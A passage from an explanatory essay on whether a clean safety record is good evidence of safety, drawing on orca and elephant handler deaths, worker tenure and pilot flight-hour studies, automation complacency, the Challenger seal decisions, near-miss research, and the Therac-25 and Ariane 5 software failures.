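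In *Private Keeping of Dangerous Wild Animals in Great Britain*, Draper, Lewis and colleagues (2024), some of whom work for the campaign group Born Free, found 210 licence holders with 3,950 animals in 2020. To calculate an accident rate, someone would also need to know how often the owners handle their animals and for how long.

### Veterans and novices do different work

Even when the hours are known, comparing veterans with novices is fair only if both did the same work. At SeaWorld's park in Orlando, new trainers learned about orcas, and how to walk around the stadium and carry buckets, before they came within ten feet of a pool. They waited eighteen months to two years for their first close interaction with an orca, and more than three years before they made decisions at the poolside. Only the most experienced trainers worked with Tilikum, a large male that had already killed a trainer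 at another park. Giving the most dangerous animals to the best handlers is sensible, but it raises the veterans' accident rate for reasons unrelated to skill.

Selection can also lower that rate. Ken Morgan, a handler at Seattle's Woodland Park Zoo, says in The Seattle Times' *Handlers Face Elephantine Risks* (1994) that most people who work with elephants "don't last a year". Elephants test newcomers, and some never accept them. A female named Bamboo knocked down Larry Zolton several times when he joined the zoo's team, and eight years later he still could not work with her, although he handled the other elephants. If the people whom elephants reject leave early, those who remain will have fewer accidents than beginners even if nobody has learned anything. Zolton also learned little about Bamboo from his years with the other elephants, although she lived in the same zoo.

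### Accidents after decades of service

John Bradford had worked at Dickerson Park Zoo in Springfield, Missouri, for 30 years and had managed its elephants for 25 (MPR News, *Zookeeper in Missouri killed by elephant*, 2013). On 11 October 2013, he and his colleagues were moving Patience, a 41-year-old female, from her stall into a chute that served as a corridor. She moved suddenly and crushed him (ABC News, *Elephant Kills Missouri Zookeeper*, 2013). The zoo used the chute several times a day, according to Born Free USA, so Bradford had probably seen thousands of uneventful trips through it. But conditions had just changed, because Patience had behaved erratically since the herd's matriarch died a week earlier, according to PRI (2013).

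It is unclear whether this was a clean record. MPR News reported that several employees were with Bradford because Patience had a history of aggression. In WTVR's *Elephant kills keeper at Springfield, Missouri, zoo* (2013), a police spokeswoman says the zoo had no previous problems with its elephants. Both statements could be true if she counted only injuries.

Much of a veteran handler's skill lies in recognising warning signs. In 1991, *Elephant Keeper Was Trampled, Witnesses Say*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted John Collette, a curator at the same Springfield zoo, about a fight between elephants that had killed a keeper in San Diego. Collette said he had never seen an elephant simply charge another, and that there would normally be "some sort of buildup". Someone who has seen many build-ups can get out of the way of the next one. That skill doesn't help if an elephant lunges without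 a build-up, or with one that nobody recognises.

Roy Horn, of the Las Vegas act Siegfried & Roy, had worked with big cats for more than forty years when a seven-year-old white tiger seized him by the neck on stage on 3 October 2003. Horn could not stop the tiger, and he survived with lasting disabilities. His partner, Siegfried Fischbacher, said that Horn had fallen ill and the tiger was trying to drag him to safety, while others who were there called it an attack.

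West Mathewson, who owned a safari lodge in South Africa, hand-reared two white lionesses and regularly took them for walks. They killed him on one of these walks in August 2020. News reports said the lionesses had escaped in 2017 and killed a man on a neighbouring property, so Mathewson must have based his trust on how they behaved with him.

### How the courts treated SeaWorld's record

The orca Tilikum was involved in three deaths. In February 1991, at a marine park in British Columbia, a 20-year-old part-time trainer died after she slipped into the pool and Tilikum held her by the thigh and repeatedly dragged her under. SeaWorld bought him the next year. In July 1999 an employee found a dead man across Tilikum's back. The man had apparently hidden in the park overnight. The authorities attributed his death to hypothermia, and nobody knows what part Tilikum played in it. On 24 February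 2010 Tilikum pulled Dawn Brancheau, a supervisor who had worked with orcas since 1996, off a shallow ledge and killed her.

SeaWorld's trainers had by then worked with Tilikum for about eighteen years, though never in deep water. The company said he had seized Brancheau by her ponytail. But its own curator of training testified that loose ponytails had been near Tilikum every day since he arrived and that he had never reached for one. A security officer thought Tilikum had taken her arm, and the judge left the question open. If the company was right, Tilikum's behavior around ponytails over those eighteen years had given no sign of what he would do that day.

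SeaWorld tried to show that its orcas were predictable by multiplying 20 whales by 10 sessions a day, 365 days a year and 22 years to get 1.6 million interactions. It compared these with 12 injuries and claimed that it could predict the whales' behaviour more than 98% of the time. The judge gave this calculation no weight. The calculation counted moving a whale to a back pool as one interaction and a twenty-minute show as another, and it did not separate swimming with a whale from standing nearby. It also left out close calls, though many of the 100 incident reports described them. Trainers decided what to report, and the manager who made the calculation admitted that "we missed a few".

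Even a reliable figure would have been less reassuring than it sounds. The company's formula implies 73,000 sessions a year. At that rate, if each session carried a one-in-a-million chance of a trainer's death, a trainer would die about every 14 years.

The orcas also had a long record of obeying an emergency signal. Trainers taught them to leave a person and come to a slap on the water, and practised this constantly in planned sessions. Trainers used recall signals in four serious incidents, including Brancheau's death and the death of another trainer two months earlier at Loro Parque, a park in Spain. The whale did not respond as trained in any of them. The successful rehearsals were good evidence that a cooperating whale would obey the signal, but not that a whale would obey it after it had stopped cooperating, which is when trainers needed it.

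When a whale misbehaved, SeaWorld's managers usually concluded that the trainer had missed a sign or made a mistake, so no accident could count against their belief that the whales were predictable. In June 1999 an orca named Kasatka tried to grab a trainer's hands and feet, and a vice-president criticised him and a colleague for ending the show early. In 2006 the same whale seized the same trainer by the foot and repeatedly pulled him under, for about eight minutes in all. He stayed calm, which may have saved his life. Experience can evidently help a trainer survive a loss of control that it did not prevent.

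In *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Thomas E. Perez* (2014), a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a decision in which a judge concluded that SeaWorld's training worked much of the time but could not make the animals predictable. SeaWorld had argued that its safety programme controlled the risk. Judge Judith Rogers, writing for the majority, treated the special precautions around the killer whale Tilikum as evidence that the company knew he was dangerous. She also cited incidents in which whales gave no warning or ignored emergency procedures. The trainers' acceptance of the risk was no defence, because the law makes the employer responsible for safety. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented and compared the shows to professional football and motor racing.

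The court had to decide whether there was enough evidence that SeaWorld had recognised a serious hazard and could feasibly have reduced it. It did not measure how much experience helps.

### Animals that become dangerous as they mature

A handler's record can also go out of date because the animal grows up. Someone who raises a lion from birth may spend thousands of hours in close contact with it before it is strong enough to kill a person. The risk of a fatal bite during those hours is close to zero. The danger can increase even if the lion's behaviour stays the same, since a cub and an adult may both pounce in play. The handler's record looks the same as before, although the lion is now strong enough to kill.

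Travis, a chimpanzee in Stamford, Connecticut, lived in Sandra Herold's home from infancy and appeared in television advertisements. In February 2009, when he was about 14 and weighed around 200 pounds, he attacked Herold's friend Charla Nash, destroying her hands and much of her face. The years when Travis was small enough for an adult to restrain were poor evidence of what would happen once he was too strong for anyone to restrain.

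A male elephant's temperament changes as well as its strength. About once a year, a mature bull enters musth, a state lasting weeks or months in which its testosterone can rise a hundredfold and it may become violent. The Seattle Times reports that a teenage elephant trampled H. Morgan Berry, a trainer and animal dealer, to death on his ranch in 1979. Many zoos take precautions before they know whether a particular bull will be safe. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Literature Review on the Welfare Implications of Elephant Training* (2008) advises keeping a barrier between handlers and mature bulls.

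SeaWorld's managers had noticed something similar in orcas. In 2007 one suggested that trainers work with certain whales only from behind a barrier during some periods of the whales' lives. On 24 December 2009, the day of the death at Loro Parque, another wrote that male whales seemed to become less consistent as they approached adolescence, and asked whether the company should limit swimming with them.

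### Protected contact

In *free contact*, the traditional method of keeping elephants, keepers walk among the animals and act as the dominant members of the herd. They use rewards and sometimes punishment, and carry a hooked stick. Priest observes that a keeper's life then depends on the elephant's obedience. In *protected contact*, the keeper stays outside the enclosure and works through openings in a steel barrier. The elephant learns to touch a foam target with its head or foot, hears a whistle when it gets this right, and receives food. It is free to walk away, which puts nobody in danger but may force the keeper to postpone trimming its feet.

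The San Diego Wild Animal Park first tried the method in a 45-day experiment in 1989, with two bulls that keepers had not handled in a shared space for years. After an elephant killed the keeper Pam Orsi in 1991, the park ran a six-month trial with the four elephants its managers considered the worst cases. The park had considered one of them, a bull named Chico, too dangerous for any direct contact unless he was sedated. Keepers could soon do routine care on him nearly every time they tried, and only slightly less often during musth. They did not need him to have a clean record, because their safety no longer depended on how he behaved.

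Priest also argued that protected contact is easier to teach. Free contact depends on a relationship with each elephant, and keepers had mostly taught it by word of mouth. A veteran's success was therefore of limited use to a new keeper, or to the veteran when working with a new elephant. With a standard set of signals and rewards, a new keeper could get the same cooperation as a familiar one.

The barrier used in protected contact does not remove all risk. John Lehnhardt, an elephant expert at the National Zoo in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the method was "not the be-all and end-all". An elephant had recently killed a British keeper who was using it. The elephant reached through the bars with its trunk and crushed him against them.

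There are no good before-and-after figures. In 2008 the American Veterinary Medical Association found a lack of data comparing handlers' safety under the two methods. Death counts allow a rough estimate. Priest counted 17 deaths between 1976 and 1994, about 0.9 a year. PETA counted 17 between 1990 and July 2015, about 0.7 a year, and newspapers reported at least five keeper deaths in 1991 and 1993. If PETA's total includes those five, at most 12 deaths remain for the 21 years after 1993, or fewer than 0.6 a year. We would expect this decline if barriers saved lives. But PETA counted everyone killed by elephants, while Priest counted only keepers, and neither adjusted for changes in the number of handlers or the hours they worked.

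Deaths in free contact continued in the meantime. The Vindicator's *Death sparks technique queries* reports that an elephant killed a Pittsburgh handler in 2002 while he was walking her and her calf through the zoo. PETA's *Elephant Incident List US only* (2021) includes a keeper whom an elephant crushed against a wall in Knoxville in 2011, after which state regulators cited the zoo for allowing free contact. Comparing free contact with working from behind a barrier would require knowing how many hours keepers spent under each, and the same problem arises in comparing veterans with novices. A better argument for barriers is that they keep elephants from reaching keepers and crushing them.

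In the United States, the Association of Zoos and Aquariums told its members to stop staff from sharing space with elephants by September 2014, with some exceptions, according to PETA's *AZA to End Free Contact With Elephants at Zoos* (2010). After an elephant killed its caretaker in Maine in 2014, the association decided to require barriers at all its zoos by 2017. The association's spokesman said there were "simply too many accidents", International Business Times reported.

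Many keepers had opposed the change. In the Los Angeles Times' *Taming Tamers*, published a year after Orsi's death, Bethany Smith, a keeper at the San Diego park, said barriers would be easier for staff, but "because we care about the elephants, we're willing to take the risks". Keepers argued that a sick elephant might be unable to reach the barrier, that they noticed injuries sooner when they were among the animals, and that someone had to settle disputes in the herd. They mostly did not claim that free contact was safe. Zolton came closer to that when he told The Seattle Times "We don't think we're at high risk", although elephants had killed three of an estimated 600 North American keepers the year before.

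Randy Rieches, the San Diego park's curator of mammals, said that the keepers felt they were "relinquishing control", whereas managers saw the change as "eliminating risk". A keeper in the yard can do more to correct an elephant, but only while the elephant accepts the keeper's authority. When the keepers pointed out that they could protect a newborn calf from a startled mother, Rieches replied that the park would rather lose the calf than risk a keeper's life.

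## Do experienced operators of machines have fewer accidents?

Experienced machine operators have fewer accidents on average than beginners. The evidence is better than for animal handlers, because insurers and licensing agencies often know how many people were working as well as how many had accidents. But workers seem to gain most of the benefit early, and they may lose part of it when they move to a different machine.

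### The first months in a job

*Trial by fire* (Breslin and Smith, 2006) combined workers' compensation records with labour-force surveys to find injury rates by time in the job. It counted compensation claims for injuries that kept someone off work. Workers in their first month were more than four times as likely to make a claim as workers with over a year in the same job. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, occupation and industry. Claim rates fell with time in the job at every age, and the pattern was stronger among older adults. Most older people who start a new job have worked for decades elsewhere, so general work experience evidently does not remove the early risk.

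Morassaei, Breslin and colleagues (2013) repeated the analysis with data from 1999 to 2008 in *Examining job tenure and lost-time claim rates in Ontario, Canada*. Claims became rarer overall in that decade, but new workers still had a higher rate than others, according to *Study finds persistence of higher injury risk for new workers*, an account by IWH, the research institute that led the work.

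Studies that use longer periods find smaller differences. WorkCare's *New Employees Who Get Injured More Likely to Have Recurrences* describes a study of 58,271 workers and 10,260 injuries, which compared people in their first six months with people who had been in the job for over two years. The newer workers' risk was 41% higher among those under 30 and 22% higher among those over 40. These results conflict less with the fourfold figure than they seem to, because if risk were four times normal in the first month and normal for the next five, it would average only 50% above normal over the six months.

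Some of the difference comes from the tasks workers are given and from their personal characteristics, rather than from learning. *Piecewise exponential models to assess the influence of job-specific experience*, a study of factory workers, points out that new employees often get the least desirable tasks and move to safer ones later. They also differ from long-serving staff in age and health. When Breslin, Tompa and colleagues (2008) adjusted for personal characteristics and other features of the work, a strong link between time in the job and absences for work disability almost disappeared. *Job tenure and work injuries* (Bena, Giraudo and colleagues, 2013) notes that time in a job can also understate experience, because many people change contracts but keep doing the same work.

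Many of the most striking figures lack a denominator, the same problem that makes animal accidents hard to interpret. For example, *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination* cites a finding that 28% of more than 86,000 injuries to mining workers happened in their first year of employment, which means little without knowing what share of miners were in their first year. The 2006 study does have a denominator and is good evidence that the first month is dangerous, but it is harder to say how much of the later decline comes from skill.

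### The "killing zone" for pilots

Pilots log their flight hours, which makes their experience easier to measure. In *The Killing Zone* (2001), the flight instructor Paul Craig argued that private pilots are at greatest risk between 50 and 350 hours, when they feel they have mastered the aircraft but have had little practice with rare emergencies. The third edition gives the same range, according to General Aviation News' *The Killing Zone Updated* (2026).

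Craig had counted accidents without dividing them by the number of pilots at each level of experience. Knecht (2015), in *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours*, did the division for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The data covered 67,687 pilots, of whom 1,868 had an accident with a serious or fatal injury between January 2003 and August 2007. Among pilots with an instrument rating, which qualifies them to fly in cloud, the number of pilots at each level of experience accounted for about 71% of the variation in the number of accidents. The killing zone therefore had many accidents largely because many pilots had that level of experience.

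A hump remained after the division, but it was broader and came later. The table gives yearly risks calculated from Knecht's fitted curves.

| Total flight hours | Yearly risk without an instrument rating | Yearly risk with an instrument rating |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.68% | 0.23% |
| 500 | 0.95% | 0.88% |
| 1,000 | 0.72% | 1.16% |
| 2,000 | 0.40% | 0.58% |
| 5,000 | 0.26% | 0.16% |

The curves peak at about 500 hours for pilots without the rating and 830 hours for those with it. At 2,000 hours, risk is still well above its eventual level of 0.25% for the first group and 0.11% for the second.

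The later part of these curves is uncertain because few pilots have thousands of hours. Knecht considers the curves fairly reliable only up to about 250 hours for pilots without the rating and 500 hours for pilots with it, and both curves peak after those points. The evidence that risk rises over the first few hundred hours is therefore stronger than the evidence about when it falls.

Even the rise may be partly an illusion, because Knecht divided accidents by the number of pilots in each band and assumed that they all fly about the same amount in a year. He acknowledges that this is false for any given pilot. By his own estimates, pilots with an instrument rating flew about 275 hours a year and the others about 67. The instrument-rated pilots had slightly more accidents per pilot but only about a quarter as many per hour, at 2.3 per 100,000 hours compared with 8.5. If newly licensed pilots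 fly little, they will seem safe for that reason alone, and if veterans fly a lot, their risk per hour will fall sooner than the table suggests.

### Moving to a new machine

A pilot may have many flying hours but very few in the aircraft they are flying today. In the early 2000s, makers of light aircraft replaced the traditional dials with computer screens, known as a glass cockpit. By 2006, more than 90% of new piston-engined light aircraft had one. The same models had recently come with dials, so the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, could compare similar aircraft with different instruments.

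AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) reports that the study covered 8,364 single-engine aircraft built between 2002 and 2006. These aircraft had 266 accidents between 2002 and 2008, 62 of them fatal. Two pilots' magazines, Aviation Safety and Plane & Pilot, give the breakdown by cockpit type and the rates per hour.

| | Screens | Dials |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
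| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

Aircraft with screens had fewer than half as many accidents per aircraft as those without them, partly because they flew fewer hours. Per hour flown, the two groups had almost the same accident rate, but the fatal accident rate was 2.4 times as high for aircraft with screens. AeroSafety World cautions that the fatal rates are based on small numbers of accidents.

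A general lack of flying experience does not explain the deaths. *NTSB's Safety Recommendation (2010)* to the FAA states that the pilots of the aircraft with screens had more total flight experience and higher qualifications than the pilots of aircraft without them.

The figures cover only pilots who had accidents. Many hours in the air did not prevent these crashes, but the figures cannot show whether experience helped other pilots avoid accidents.

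Hours on type, meaning hours in the same model of aircraft, were also a poor measure, because the records did not distinguish between a model with dials and the same model with screens. A pilot could have a thousand hours on type but almost none with the instruments in the aircraft they were flying. According to the NTSB letter, pilots of aircraft with screens had more hours on type, while AeroSafety World's account of the full study reports no significant difference.

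In an accident at Luna, New Mexico, in April 2007, something blocked the aircraft's pitot tube, a small intake used to measure airspeed. With dials, the pilot would have lost only the airspeed reading. This aircraft had screens, which also stopped showing altitude and rate of climb, and showed only a message that the air data computer had failed. A pilot with years of experience with dials would have expected a different failure. The NTSB concluded that knowledge of one display system is unlikely to transfer to another, and recommended training for specific equipment. General Aviation News (2010) reported that the NTSB's chairman, Deborah Hersman, said even thousands of hours with conventional instruments were not enough preparation.

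Owners also used the aircraft with screens for longer trips and flew them more in cloud, where accidents are more often fatal. Flight schools made more use of the aircraft with dials, which tended to have accidents at low speed during take-off and landing. The manufacturers' association objected to the study on these grounds, according to Aviation Safety. A follow-up by the pilots' association AOPA found that screens had changed little, and that the class of aircraft and its typical use mattered more. It also found that newer models with at least 200 horsepower had a fatal accident rate over 60% higher than comparable older ones, partly because they probably flew more at night and in cloud, General Aviation News (2012) reported.

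The NTSB figures are weak evidence that screens themselves are dangerous. They are better evidence that people operate in harder conditions when they get a more capable machine, as owners of the new aircraft did. The pilots' records from easier flights with simpler instruments were therefore only partly relevant.

### How a clean record weakens precautions

Even on the same machine, a clean record can lead an operator to drop the habits that produced it. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each use if the operator does a tedious check first, and a 1 in 1,000 chance without the check. After years without an incident, the operator stops checking. The next 500 uses still have a 61% chance of being free of incidents. If the check were useless, that chance would be 95%, so 500 clean uses are only weak evidence that it is useless (a likelihood ratio of 1.6). But to the operator,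 the record looks as good as before, and the work takes less time.

Something similar happens when people supervise automatic systems. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In a typical one, participants carry out some flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitors the engines, and they must catch any faults it misses. They catch far fewer if the system has been consistently reliable than if its reliability has varied. They do much better when monitoring is their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other work competes for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it.

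Paying less attention to something that rarely fails is sensible. But if its record was clean because a person was catching the failures, that record is out of date once the person pays less attention. If an automatic system fails once in 10,000 uses and its operator catches 90% of the failures, there will be one incident per 100,000 uses. If the operator later catches only 30%, there will be seven, even though the system fails no more often than before.

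Dangerous slopes usually hold, so crossing one safely can also mislead people about the risk of avalanches. In *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, McCammon (2004) studied 715 American accidents between 1972 and 2003 and scored each party by how many of seven obvious signs of danger were present, such as recent avalanches nearby. Among the 484 accidents where the party's training was known, 43% involved someone with formal avalanche training. Parties with advanced training exposed themselves to more danger signs on familiar ground than on unfamiliar ground, and on familiar ground they faced about as many as parties with little or no training.

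Training did change what people did about the danger. In McCammon, in *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States*,

 an earlier study of 344 accidents, the typical untrained party had faced 2.1 danger signs and taken 1.1 precautions, such as carrying a rescue beacon or crossing a slope one at a time. The typical party with advanced training had also faced 2.1 danger signs, but had taken 3.4 precautions. McCammon describes how people with some training watch friends take chances on dangerous slopes without harm, and lower their own estimate of the risk.

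Both studies include only parties that had accidents, so they leave out trained skiers who saw signs of danger and turned back. McCammon says the results are preliminary and cannot establish what caused the accidents. The results are consistent with complacency on familiar slopes, but careful local skiers may also have had good reasons to think a slope they knew was safer.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

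The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known account of how a whole organisation can lower its standards in this way. It traces how engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol responded to repeated damage to the shuttle's booster seals. Each time, the engineers analysed this departure from the design and found reasons to consider it an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. After it returned, they came to expect the damage they had just accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. In her account, nobody had to break the rules, because the engineers followed the official procedures for accepting risk.

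Feynman criticised the same reasoning in his appendix and compared it to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". If a six-chamber revolver is equally likely to hold one bullet or none, then by Bayes' rule one safe shot only lowers the chance that it holds a bullet from 50% to 45%.

The flights without seal damage helped show that cold was dangerous, but only when compared with the flights that had damage. On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers worried that cold would stop the seals from working. The discussion concentrated on flights with seal damage, which had happened in both warm and cool weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later added the flights without damage. Seals had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and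 on all four flights at 63°F or colder. The engineers expected the seals to be at about 30°F for Challenger's launch. No earlier flight had launched with seals nearly that cold, so the 24 safe returns were very little evidence that it was safe to launch that morning.

Airline pilots can also drift into risky habits. In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 ran off the end of a short runway at Burbank, California, went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach that had worked before. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* cites this as a clear example of normalization of deviance.

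### Experiments on near misses

Case studies like these begin with a disaster and look backwards, which makes the warnings seem more obvious than they were. Experiments avoid this problem. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. They judged the manager by the outcome, even when it was partly due to luck.

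In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also affect people's own choices. All participants read data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often and felt safer, though its members had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

That last finding matters because it can be rational to become more confident after a near miss. Any occasion that ends without harm is some evidence that failure is unlikely. But people who take more risk without believing that failure has become less likely are not reasoning this way. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that their sense of danger comes from associations with past events, while their estimate of how likely failure is comes from deliberate reasoning.

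Expertise in risk does not seem to stop people from becoming less cautious after a near miss. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes experiments about hurricanes that included both members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. After a near miss, both groups bought less insurance, with some people buying none, and were less willing to evacuate.

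Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The researchers explain on PreventionWeb that seeing it as a disaster that almost happened can counteract this. For example, after a tree falls beside a house in a storm, the homeowner may think that the house is in a safe place, or that the next tree could hit it.

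### Organisations that learn from near misses

Airlines sometimes use near misses to become safer. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) analysed American airlines from 1990 to 2007, comparing each with itself over time. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. Madsen told Georgetown University that airlines learn from a near miss when it belongs to a recognised category that has already caused accidents.

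A long record without crashes did not stop the airlines from learning, provided they recognised the warnings. This is encouraging evidence that success does not always breed complacency. But the need to recognise warnings also means that the airlines learned least about new kinds of danger, the kind a new machine is most likely to bring.

Near misses can also reveal differences between accident-free records. One study used surveillance data from four American airports for a month in which no aircraft collided on the taxiways. The table shows how often two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision.

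| Airport | Close calls | Aircraft interactions | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |

Atlanta had the most close calls, but Memphis had by far the highest rate. The numbers are small, and Madsen and colleagues add that a high rate might mean either that a collision is more likely or that the controllers and pilots are skilled at handling aircraft close together. To tell which, an airport would have to investigate what prevented each collision. It could have been a safeguard, such as a controller's warning that made a pilot brake, or luck, such as the other aircraft running late.

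People also have to notice near misses before they can investigate them. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on a study of NASA by Madsen and his co-authors, which found that people recognised near misses better when they saw their project as important and when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. An organisation that starts to take near misses seriously may therefore record more of them at first, even as its operations become safer.

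## What happened when trusted software and aircraft designs were carried over to new machines?

Manufacturers usually reuse existing software and parts in new machines, often partly because those parts have a good record. In three well-documented cases, involving a radiotherapy machine, a rocket and an airliner, that record was poor evidence about the new machine. Investigators could examine the designs, test plans and correspondence, so we know much more about what had changed than we usually do after an animal attack.

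### The "proven in use" argument

Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, engineers should use components that have been assessed against the standard. The IEC, which publishes it, acknowledges that software engineers often prefer to build on existing software instead of starting from scratch (IEC, 2016). They may use an unassessed component only if they can show that it is "proven in use".

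According to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a guide for users of the standard, the requirements are very demanding. The user needs a log of failures, enough recorded hours in a clearly comparable application, and a revision history showing that the version of the component with the good record is the one going into the new system. The log must separate dangerous failures from safe ones. For example, an emergency valve that closes for no reason only stops production, while one that fails to close may cause an explosion.

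These requirements match the terms in the earlier formula p ≈ 3/(nd). The failure probability p is a single number only if the version and the conditions stay the same. The hours in use give n, and the quality of failure reporting determines d, the share of incidents that people notice.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and government files.

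Some of the Therac-25's software came from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. AECL and a French partner had made both by adding a computer to an older machine that already worked without one. The computer made treatment more convenient, but hardware safeguards called interlocks still prevented the beam from coming on in a dangerous configuration. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of these interlocks and relied on software for much of the protection they had provided.

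The main danger in such a machine is a mismatch between the beam and the equipment in front of it. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment because a metal filter absorbs much of the output. If the beam comes on at that current without the filter in place, the patient receives a huge overdose.

At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, a Therac-25 had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a software fault meant it could miss a correction made during that time. The patient was prescribed 180 rads and, according to later simulations, received between 16,500 and 25,000. Three weeks later the machine overdosed another patient in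 the same way, and both men died.

The operator's experience made this accident more likely. A beginner would probably have typed too slowly to trigger the fault, but the operator had become fast with practice. She was also used to the machine stopping for trivial reasons, so when it displayed "Malfunction 54" she pressed the key to continue. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

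AECL had put too much trust in the software's history. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software faults, partly on the grounds that extensive testing, including use "under field conditions", had reduced them. AECL also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. Leveson points out that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL assumed it was safe because it was reliable.

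Hospitals also had an incomplete record. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed an unexplained skin reaction, AECL told the hospital in February 1986 that the Therac-25 could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. AECL had learned of an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer but had not told the hospital, so the machine's record looked clean from Yakima.

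### The same fault in the Therac-20

The Therac-20 contained the same software fault as the machine in Tyler, but it injured nobody because its hardware circuits kept the beam off each time the fault occurred. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that the centre's Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. The fuses could blow three times a week and then not at all for months. After the accidents in Tyler, Borger found that certain ways of editing the treatment settings blew the fuses, and he traced this to the same fault.

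Reuse went well with the Therac-20. Its makers modified routines from the Therac-6 to handle a second type of treatment, a change that can easily introduce faults. But they kept the interlocks, so a patient's safety did not depend on the software being correct. The clean record came from the software and the interlocks together, and AECL carried only part of that combination over to the Therac-25.

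The success was only partial, because fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine and nobody had recognised the blown fuses as near misses. If AECL had known why they blew, it would have had a warning about the software before it removed the interlocks.

AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and added an independent hardware shutdown, along with many other changes. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that the agency could not be certain that every software fault had been found, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe if another appeared. Independent hardware protection has since become less common. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a look back after thirty years, that software often controls the hardware backups still in use.

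We cannot tell from a few famous failures how often reuse goes wrong, because successful reuse seldom leads to an investigation. We know about the Therac-20's fault only because physicists looked for it after patients had died on another machine.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded less than 40 seconds after takeoff on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system was practically the same as the one that had worked well on Ariane 4, particularly in its software.

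The fault was in a program that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 this program kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a last-moment stop. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but its developers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

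That was a reasonable concern, since any change can introduce a new fault. But unchanged software can also fail if conditions change. The program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's load, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

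On Ariane 4, the number for horizontal speed stayed within the software's limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number exceeded the limit. The error shut down the navigation unit's computer. The backup unit was running the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

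Engineers could have found the fault in Ariane 5's inertial reference unit through ground tests. But the project's partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that flight path. In 1992 they also decided to use a software model of the unit in full-flight simulations instead of the real one, partly because they considered the unit already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

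The board concluded that it had been risky to assume that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. It recommended that engineers identify the assumptions hidden in the code and check them against the new rocket. It also criticised the project's wider tendency to consider software correct until it was shown to be at fault, and favoured the opposite presumption.

### How much the two records could have shown

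Even without these changes, neither record was long enough to support a strong claim. Schäbe and Braband estimated how much each system had been used, assuming for the sake of argument that the other requirements for a proven-in-use claim were met.

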